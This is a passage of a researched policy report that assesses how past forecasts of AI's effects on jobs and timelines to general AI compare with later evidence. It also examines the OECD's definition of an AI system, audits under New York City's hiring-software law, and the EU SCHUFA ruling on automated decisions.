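Other researchers had objected early on that machines take over tasks but seldom whole occupations. Arntz and colleagues estimated the risk from what individual workers said they did, and found that 9% of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and across the richer countries of the OECD. Critics of the 47% estimate usually cited this figure, but it is not much more reliable. The survey behind it sorted workers into only 39 broad groups, which Coelli and Borland think explains most of the difference between the two estimates.

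Researchers have since built many measures of "exposure", meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could affect. They start from different evidence. Felten and colleagues linked progress on AI benchmarks to the abilities that jobs require. Webb looked for overlap between the wording of patents and job tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had people rate how suitable work activities were for machine learning. Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a system like ChatGPT could at least double the speed of a task.

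The research group Epoch AI compared several of these measures and found little agreement. Between the two most similar AI-focused measures, one explained only 8% of the variation in the other. Other pairs had no correlation.

One problem is that "exposed" can mean that a machine does the task alone, which threatens the job; that a worker does it faster with help, which may make the job more productive; or that a less skilled worker can now do it, which brings in cheaper competitors. Epoch AI found that much of the literature doesn't carefully distinguish these meanings.

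Most AI-focused measures do agree that managers and professionals have middling to high exposure, which contradicts the 2013 study. Frey and Osborne had found that risk fell steeply as pay and education rose, and predicted that computers would mainly replace low-skill, low-wage workers. Data on how people use AI support the AI-focused measures. Broady and colleagues report that Tomlinson and colleagues analysed 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from 2024 and found AI most applicable to jobs that involve writing, editing, programming, sales and customer service. A government that had used the 2013 list to decide who needed retraining would have focused on workers such as dishwashers while overlooking copywriters.

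### Employment from 2019 to 2024

Coelli and Borland first tested the scores against employment well before ChatGPT, using changes in American employment from 2013 to 2018. Employment in high-risk occupations grew by about 7%, more slowly than in the rest, though the difference was statistically weak. Once the two economists accounted for whether an occupation was routine, the scores had no additional explanatory power. The routine distinction came from the older theory that Frey and Osborne had set out to replace, and it explained the changes in employment better.

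In July 2026 Broady and colleagues published a test that covers the arrival of chatbots. They took the 40 occupations where Tomlinson and colleagues had found AI most applicable and the 40 where they had found it least applicable. They could match 70 of these 80 to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and they compared employment in 2019 and 2024.

| Frey and Osborne's risk group | Matched occupations | Average change in employment | Largest fall | Largest rise |
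|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | Telemarketers, −51% | Models, +131% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | Production workers' helpers, −45% | Personal financial advisers, +29% |
| Low | 16 | +8% | Mathematicians, −16% | Prosthodontists, +55% |

The low-risk group did best, as Frey and Osborne would have expected. But each average counts every occupation equally, however few people work in it. If the occupation "models" were left out, the high-risk figure would be about −6%, the same as for moderate risk. Much of the low-risk group's growth came from prosthodontists, who replace missing teeth, and supervisors of firefighters, whose numbers grew by 35%. Chatbots posed little threat to either job. Among people who write for a living, the number of authors grew by 4%, while editors fell by 1% and journalists by 6%.

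Frey and Osborne's 2023 reappraisal cited the high automation score for fashion models as an early glimpse of generative AI, since companies were by then producing digital models in large numbers. But employment of human models more than doubled.

Employment in the jobs where AI was most applicable rose by 4.05% from 2019 to 2024, to 8.62 million, slightly below its 2023 peak of 8.66 million. Employment in the jobs where AI was least applicable, mostly manual work, ended the period slightly below its 2019 level.

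These results are weak evidence about AI. The seventy occupations are a tenth of Frey and Osborne's list, and because Broady and colleagues drew them from the two extremes of AI applicability, they leave out most ordinary jobs, including cashiers and truck drivers. The pandemic fell in the middle of the period and hit manual work hardest. The data stop in 2024, before AI agents could do much. Mathematicians lost 16% of their jobs, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI, but the loss came two years before AI began settling famous problems in their field. Broady and colleagues say that their results do not prove that automation or AI caused any of the changes.

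Frey and Osborne did not quite forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear, and their "decade or two" lasts until 2033. As a forecast of job losses, the figure has so far been far too high.

### Young workers and the date of the decline

The most worrying findings concern people at the start of their careers. Using payroll records up to mid-2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was about 19% below where it would otherwise have been. The shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. It remained when they excluded technology firms and controlled for interest rates, but it narrowed when they controlled for education. Frank and colleagues, who report these results, doubt that language models were the main cause.

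Estimates based on monthly unemployment insurance records show that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November, and levelled off after the launch. Millions of LinkedIn profiles show that the graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting fewer of the most exposed jobs before the launch. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found that job advertisements in exposed occupations had started to fall before ChatGPT, and about equally for junior and senior posts.

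Something else must have started the decline. American interest rates began rising steeply in March 2022, and technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. When Frank and colleagues allowed for interest rates, exposure to language models after ChatGPT's launch explained almost none of the remaining change in unemployment risk.

That is strong evidence against blaming ChatGPT for the start of the trouble, but weaker evidence about what kept the gap for young workers growing. The unemployment records miss many new graduates, who often can't claim benefits. They also end in October 2025, while the payroll records continue for about eight more months, when agents were much more capable. Frank is affiliated with Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, although other groups have reached similar results. In Denmark, researchers found almost universal use of chatbots in workplaces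 that supported them, and no measurable effect on earnings.

### What happened to programmers' output

Programming is a good test of whether people lose their jobs when a machine can do their tasks, because AI has taken over more of it than of almost any other skilled work. In an early experiment, programmers using GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code, built a simple web server 55% faster than a control group, according to Epoch AI. Google found that a similar tool in everyday use cut the time for each round of changes by only 6%. Across several occupations, Frank and colleagues put the gains from generative AI at roughly 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in real workplaces.

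The newer tools do far more than suggest the next line of code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share the firm later reversed did not rise.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it. This work probably now limits how fast software is produced, and it is one reason why AI that writes most of the code has not simply replaced the people who used to write it.

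Frey and Osborne ended their 2013 paper by advising that low-skill workers would "have to acquire creative and social skills" to win the race against technology. They wrongly assumed that machines would lack those skills, but the advice may still have been sound. Frank and colleagues used university syllabi to estimate how much of each graduate's education covered tasks that language models can do, such as writing and coding. After ChatGPT's launch, graduates with more of this education found their first jobs slightly sooner and earned slightly more in the occupations most exposed to AI. More able students may have chosen those courses, but if employers no longer valued people who can write and code, these graduates should have done worse.

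## The 2016 White House report and the belief that general AI was decades away

The Obama White House, like Frey and Osborne, expected automation to hurt low-wage workers most. It published its main statement on AI, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in October 2016, after holding five public workshops and collecting 161 written responses. The report came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* mostly covers practical matters such as drones, driverless cars, biased risk scores and the shortage of AI specialists. Only about a page deals with "general AI", which the council concluded current policy could largely leave aside.

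### The council's argument

The council used "narrow AI" for systems that handle specific areas, such as strategic games, translation or image recognition. General AI was a "notional future AI system" at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The argument had four steps:

1. Narrow AI is a collection of separate problems, and each seems to need methods of its own.
2. Researchers have tried for decades to reach general AI by expanding narrow solutions, with little success, so a "broad chasm" seems to separate the two.
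3. Private-sector experts agree that general AI is at least decades away.
4. Long-term concerns about super-intelligent general AI should therefore have "little impact on current policy".

The council also supported its conclusion by arguing that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It wrote that the best preparation in either case was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and pay for research on future ones.

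That claim, which implies that the date hardly matters, is plausible only if general AI is a long way off. A government that expects general AI within five years has reasons to inspect laboratories and protect models from theft, neither of which is needed to make today's cars and drones safer.

The forecast that general AI was decades away depended on the idea of a chasm between narrow and general AI. This was arguably the weakest part of the argument, though it was widely accepted at the time. It implied that nothing important lay between a translation program and a machine that equals people at everything. The council left narrow products to existing regulators and superintelligence to researchers, and it had no plan for a model that does many different tasks fairly well.

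The National Science and Technology Council was also less sure of the date than its conclusion suggests. The covering letter called general AI "very unlikely" in the next 20 years, meaning before late 2036. According to a footnote, expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries away. The council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. It also cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The council took this as a sign that AI would be difficult to forecast, but still relied on a forecast of 20 years or more.

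### Responses in 2016

Few specialists would have objected to the estimate that general AI was decades away. The first Stanford study, published a month earlier, also found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The White House report cited that study, so the two documents are not independent evidence.

The bluntest published objection came from Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002. The council had said that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) thought it was better to compare AI to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the White House was knowingly understating AI's impact to avoid alarming the public.

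Hibbard gave no date for general AI and did not dispute the council's date. He argued that the council's advice was weak because it had underestimated AI's impact. The council had recommended transparency for state and local systems that receive federal money, whereas he wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He expected companies to object that this would help competitors or criminals. He replied that Volkswagen had hidden its emissions cheating in software protected as a trade secret, and that governments should look for powerful AI systems as they already look for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

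Hibbard wanted different policies because he expected more from AI, so his proposals undermine the claim that the right policies were the same either way. He also predicted the direction of the technology better than the council did. He wrote that the richest technology companies were working hard on machines that could converse as well as people. Such machines might become intimate companions with great power to manipulate their users, he wrote, presenting this as the premise for a horror film.

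Other responses were milder. Within five weeks of the report's release, Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, described it in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) as a summary of evidence from a wide variety of sources. In *Artificial Intelligence and the "Good Society"* (2018), Cath, Wachter and colleagues compared it with parliamentary reports from the EU and the UK. They thought all three covered the ethical, social and economic topics adequately but lacked a long-term political vision.

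### The milestones

The council did not simply trust its forecast. It asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was approaching, and they tended to give three kinds of answer:

- **Broader tasks.** One system would handle a wider range of loosely defined work. The council's example was a robot that does routine housecleaning as well as a person.
- **Fewer methods.** A single technique would cover applications that had previously needed several.
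- **Transfer of learning.** A model trained to translate English into Spanish would find it much easier to learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

The National Science and Technology Council recommended that its subcommittee on machine learning watch for such milestones, update the list and report regularly to senior officials. It also wanted the government to watch for milestones in other countries, and companies to tell the government when a milestone was likely soon.

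This was good advice, and the milestones were well chosen. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Within about four years, other researchers were using it for images and protein structures as well as text. By 2020 GPT-3 could do new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, more than the council's example of transfer required. Two of the three milestones had appeared within four or five years, but the housecleaning robot still has not.

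What the government did with the advice is harder to determine. The administration left office three months after publishing it. The subcommittee only had to "consider" reporting to the public, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it was monitoring developments. One recommendation quickly led to a follow-up study of automation and jobs, which the White House published in December 2016. The request to companies had no legal force. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to notify the government when they trained the most powerful models, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

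Universities did much of the public monitoring instead. The AI Index, an annual survey of progress that grew out of AI100, is published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Its ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), found that leading models had gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. The report also found that tests meant to last for years now become too easy within months. A list of milestones therefore needs frequent revision.

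The council also warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and progress harder to follow, which has happened. The leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, so a government that watches only public releases will learn of milestones late.

Better monitoring might not have changed policy, though. The 2021 Stanford panel knew what GPT-3 could do and still judged that language models had no deep understanding of text. If officials had received a timely report on transfer learning in 2020, their advisers would probably have told them much the same.

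### AI100 in 2026

AI100 began with a 2008–09 panel on the long-term future of AI, whose questions proved too large for a single study. Eric Horvitz proposed a century-long programme, and Stanford accepted it in 2014. Every five years a new panel answers the same standing questions, so the series is unusually useful for seeing how expert opinion has changed.

The third study, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the study's panel compared developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments and concluded that, even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be. The panel listed the creative industries, mathematics and software development as fields that AI was already transforming, although people had believed them to be beyond its reach. It also found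 that some risks once regarded as pure science fiction were emerging.

Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, who chaired the panel, said that since 2021 general-purpose tools had gone from "a point of speculation to an everyday reality". The panel's members wrote, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it," as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*.

The panel thought that training ever larger models on ever more data was running into shortages of good data and affordable computing power, a judgment that may already need revising. Twelve days later OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict unseen text. The evaluation group METR used this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from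 2022 through 2025. Better algorithms, which the panel expected to drive the next phase, may be part of the explanation. But anyone who took "limits" to mean a slowdown would have been misled, as readers of Frey and Osborne were in 2023.

### How good the forecasts were

The belief in "at least decades" came from experts. The best evidence of what experts thought in 2016 is a survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Replies came from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by about 2061 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

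The researchers also estimated when AI would reach particular milestones. The table shows the year by which they thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple, readable programs in Python | about 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did so in 2021 |
| Write a school history essay that gets high marks | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do so by 2023 |
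| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | about 2050 | Reached in 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | about 2060 | Largely reached in 2026 |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not reached |

The fourth row includes the word "largely" because the survey also required the machine to think up the theorems, whereas the best-known results of 2026 settle questions that people had posed. The experts were still off by about 25 years on the Putnam and may be off by more than 30 on research. They were much closer on programming and essays.

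Their answers also depended on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to carry out every occupation, which is nearly the same question as the one about every task, and the answer was more than 120 years in the future. People with a settled view would not differ by some 75 years because of the wording, so an official who heard that the experts agreed should have asked what they agreed on.

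Later surveys brought the date forward, slowly at first and then by about 13 years in a single year. In 2022, researchers still estimated that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2060. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, the 2,778 researchers surveyed estimated 2047.

Forecasters with better records also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people who have been unusually accurate about world events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute reviewed the tournament that year and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, although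 neither group was clearly more accurate across all the questions settled by then.

Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025, which critics had dismissed as hype, also turned out too slow.

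Many of the same institutions expected driverless cars far too early, so forecasts about AI do not always err on the slow side. When forecasters were wrong in the past decade, they mostly underestimated progress in language, code and mathematics and overestimated progress with machines in the physical world.

### How one model became broad

The council thought it "tempting but incorrect" to infer broad abilities from success at one task. This was right about chess, because a program that learns to win at chess learns nothing about medicine. But a model trained on the single task of predicting text learns to do many others. Language models became broad gradually as developers improved them, with no sudden jump from narrow to general ability, and researchers still find it hard to predict which ability will come next.

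In late 2026 the same kinds of model that answer children's questions also do original mathematics. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

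On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. Linear operators are rules that turn one vector into another. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a space with infinitely many dimensions must keep some smaller part of that space within itself. The paper gives a counterexample, which computer proof checkers confirmed, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

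The council's 2016 forecast may still prove correct if general AI has to match people across the full range of cognitive tasks, because these systems are uneven. They are still unreliable at controlling robots, for example. But that definition is of little use to a government, because a model can find weaknesses in software, or persuade a lonely teenager of something false, while remaining worse than most people at other work. If officials wait for AI to become general before they act, most of the harm will already have happened.

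### Forecasts in late 2026

Some forecasters now expect the council's date to prove wrong. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. Another group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026).

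These are small groups that already expected rapid progress, and the first bases its forecast mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one laboratory. Even if their dates are several years too early, general AI would still arrive before late 2036, which the council considered very unlikely in its covering letter. In 2016 the council described AI that designs better AI as something people "have long speculated" about, but models now write most of the code at the leading laboratories.

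### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this attention to capability is misplaced. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, developing products, and the time people and organisations need to change how they work. Electric motors did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They want governments to make society more resilient to many kinds of harm rather than build policy around superintelligence.

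Their argument reaches a conclusion close to the council's without relying on the chasm, and evidence supports it. The Stanford panel found that AI's economic effects did not yet show up in national statistics or in companies' returns, despite more investment than in earlier booms. "AI is not yet paying its way," the panel wrote, according to Constantin. The gap between the code that programmers now produce and the software they release is consistent with this finding.

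Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI quickly, including professionals who did not wait for their institutions. A doctor can consult a chatbot on a phone immediately, whereas a factory owner had to rebuild the factory to use electricity well. The reply is strongest for AI laboratories, which can use a new model in their own research the day they finish it. Progress can therefore accelerate while hospitals and banks are still deciding whether to adopt the model.

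Criminals also adopt AI without waiting for institutions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents from September 2026, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The agency's other findings partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they were not new types of attack, and ordinary good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

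## Rules written for systems that score people: the OECD definition and New York City's hiring law

By the late 2010s, many hospitals, banks and employers already used software to score patients, borrowers and job applicants. Lawmakers had this kind of scoring in mind when they wrote rules for AI.

The assumption that AI systems score people shaped New York City's 2021 law on hiring software. It also shaped the definition of an AI system that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2019. The OECD could fix its definition by changing a few words. New York's law is harder to fix because it relies on that assumption to determine who owes a duty to whom.

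### The OECD's definition in 2019 and 2023

OECD countries began work on a definition in 2018. According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, they chose to define an "AI system" rather than AI itself because a system is more tangible for policymakers. They adopted the definition in May 2019, together with five principles, and the OECD announced a revised version on 8 November 2023.

| Subject | 2019 | 2023 |
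|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Input | not mentioned | the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| What the outputs influence | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
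| Variation between systems | levels of autonomy | levels of autonomy "and adaptiveness after deployment" |

"Human-defined" was the hardest phrase to defend. The developer of a language model explicitly trains it to predict the next word, but the model also picks up objectives from the text it imitates, and the OECD concedes that the engineers may not know what these are. The OECD's explanation of the change used the example of ChatGPT, which also acquires objectives from people's feedback on its answers. The old wording was already doubtful for simpler systems, since a driving program may contain the rule "stop at a red light" without any explicit aim of preventing accidents. The OECD still holds that someone can always trace a system's objectives back to the human who began its development.

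The word "content" was added to cover generative AI. Karathanasis (2023), in *Defining AI Systems*, quotes Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist behind the new definition, who argued that content such as text, video or images is "technically, a sub-set" of predictions, recommendations or decisions. On this view, the 2019 definition already covered ChatGPT. Russell is right about the mechanism, since language models do work by prediction. But an official who read "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in 2019 would have thought of a credit score and probably not of a speech written by software. The extra word is worth having if readers would otherwise need to know how the software works to see that the definition covers it.

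The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" for clarity and for consistency with other international texts. The change also removes the suggestion that virtual environments are unreal, when someone can lose their savings to a fraudster in a chat window.

The mention of input matters because the OECD counts a user's prompt as input, so the definition now accounts for the person who sets the task. "Adaptiveness" covers systems that keep learning after release. The OECD warns that such learning can invalidate earlier assurances about a system's safety, which is a problem for any law that relies on periodic testing.

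The principles needed less revision than the definition. When the OECD countries revised them in May 2024, they kept all five, which deal with well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. They added material on misinformation, on misuse outside a system's intended purpose, on overriding or shutting down systems that misbehave, and on the environment. Under the 2019 transparency principle, people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge its outcome using information about the logic behind the "prediction, recommendation or decision". The 2024 text added "content" to that list too, but it is much less clear what it would mean to challenge a paragraph of advice than a refused loan.

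The five principles lasted partly because they are so general that hardly any machine could have proved them wrong. The OECD says that people who apply its definition in a specific context may need to narrow it with further criteria. New York City's hiring law is an example of such narrowing.

### What New York's law covers

Councilwoman Laurie Cumbo proposed the law in early 2020, before GPT-3 came out. The council passed it in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States.

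New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144* (2021) applies to an "automated employment decision tool". The tool must issue "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and an employer must use that output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening candidates. The city's consumer and worker protection department defined these phrases in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer has to ask three questions:

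1. Does the software produce a prediction about a person, such as their likely success in the job, or put them into a group? A computer must also have chosen at least some of the inputs or their weights.
2. Is the result a simplified output, meaning a score, tag, recommendation or ranking? Software that only translates or transcribes existing text doesn't count.
3. Does the employer rely on that output alone, give it more weight than any other single criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways?

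If the answer to all three is yes, the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the department's rule doesn't oblige the employer to provide one. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

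All these duties fall on the employer. According to guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the company that built the tool is not responsible for the audit.

### How an auditor calculates an impact ratio

The audit compares how often people in different groups get through. For each group the auditor divides the number who advanced by the number who applied, which gives the selection rate. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job:

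| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0.50 / 0.50 = 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 54 | 36% | 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72 |

Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. A ratio of 0.72 would be some evidence that the tool puts women at a disadvantage and a reason to investigate, but not proof of illegal discrimination. A tool with a ratio of 0.85 could still discriminate illegally.

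Auditors must do the calculation by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, because the separate calculations can miss a difference that the combined one shows. In an example in the city's rule, women's ratio is 0.979 overall, but Native American women's is 0.789. Only seven of the 17 Native American women succeeded, and one more success would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids alarms based on very small numbers, but it also means the smallest minorities can go unexamined.

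Some tools score applicants and leave the choice to the employer. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, almost everyone invited can come from one group even if two groups have equal shares above the median.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. One of the city's examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and has an impact ratio of 0.58 for white applicants. Under the law, an employer could publish that result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

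### A recruiter with a chat model

A recruiter in Manhattan with 60 applications for one job might paste them into a general-purpose chat model, ask for a short summary of each, and then ask how the applicants compare.

Model-written summaries of applicants probably fall outside the law. A paragraph about someone's career is not a score, a tag or a ranking, and is hard to call a prediction about the person. Russell's argument that all content is a kind of prediction might bring summaries under the law, but the examples in New York's rule concern a candidate's fit, skills or likely success. The exemption for translation and transcription doesn't clearly apply either, because a summary leaves things out, and those omissions can determine who gets an interview. A model can influence the decision without scoring anyone, for example by mentioning one applicant's career break and another's prize.

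If the model compares the applicants and replies that three are the strongest, it is making a recommendation. That one follow-up question brings the conversation under the definition, even though the software hasn't changed.

Whether the law applies then depends on how the recruiter uses the model's answer. In August 2023, LexisNexis quoted a lawyer's view that an algorithm's initial suggestions would probably not fall under the law if staff reviewed every application and gave the suggestions no extra deference. If the recruiter reads only the files of the three applicants named, the model's answer has eliminated the other 57, and the law should apply. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's slides for auditors, *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), describe a similar case, in which software determines who gets an interview.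 But a recruiter who skims all 60 files after reading the model's answer may not know how much it influenced the decision, and an inspector won't know either.

Even a conscientious employer would struggle to comply when using a chat model. The auditor needs records of who applied and who advanced, which a chat window doesn't organize in a form an auditor can use. The results also depend on the recruiter's prompt, so an audit would have to cover the model and the prompt together, and the prompt may change from week to week. The rules allow an employer that has never used a tool to rely on an audit of other employers' data, even if those employers were hiring for other kinds of job, but such an audit would be of little use for a chat model. A recruiter who decided to use the model would also have to notify candidates and wait two weeks.

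The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific position. It therefore does not apply when an AI agent searches thousands of profiles and invites five people to apply, even if the agent passes over many suitable people.

Unforeseeable technology does not fully explain the definition's narrowness. ChatGPT had been public for more than four months when the department adopted its final rule in April 2023, and vendors were already selling summaries of résumés to hiring managers. According to Gerchick and colleagues' review of earlier research, industry lobbying helped shape the definition. A broader one was possible. Australian guidance for officials who commission new legislation, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), counts generating a summary for a decision maker as automated decision-making. However, it concerns government decisions rather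 than private hiring, and it imposes no audits, so including summaries is less burdensome.

### The missing audits

Researchers have had trouble finding out whether employers obey the law. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, with up to 30 minutes for each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit. The sample came largely from employers that hire graduates of Cornell University, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

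The low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law. An employer with no audit may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't influence hiring decisions enough for the law to cover it. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Two companies can use the same software and only one may need an audit, because they describe their hiring processes differently.

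For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, including reports from about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386. The two results differ less than they appear to, because the 53% counts audits with at least one low ratio, and a single audit can contain dozens of ratios.

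The published figures may also make the tools look fairer than they are. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest ratios a group could have had if all the applicants with missing data belonged to it. On that assumption, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Some auditors had not used real applicants, and one had produced candidates' scores with a random-number function.

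Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. An unfavourable audit could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed the published material of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. The city relied on complaints from the public, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. The city accepted most of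 the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warned the law firm's clients that the department responsible for enforcing the law has since gained money and staff and become more aggressive about enforcement in general.

Language models caused very little of this failure, although chat models give employers another way to avoid the law. Wright and colleagues did their fieldwork less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and the employers' discretion, the missing data and the misrouted calls would have weakened the law even without chatbots. The law still had some effect. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law.

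### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European law had an older and broader rule on automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies may still make them in some cases, such as when a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented. They must then explain the logic and let the person contest the decision or ask for a human to intervene, as HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025) sets out.

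The word "solely" in Article 22 gave companies an obvious way to avoid the rule. A credit agency could say that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision, while the bank could say that an employee had approved the refusal. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, made the first argument when a woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had calculated her score. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret.

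The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted, the applicant would lose the protection the rule was meant to provide, because the agency would not have to give her an explanation and the bank would be unable to.

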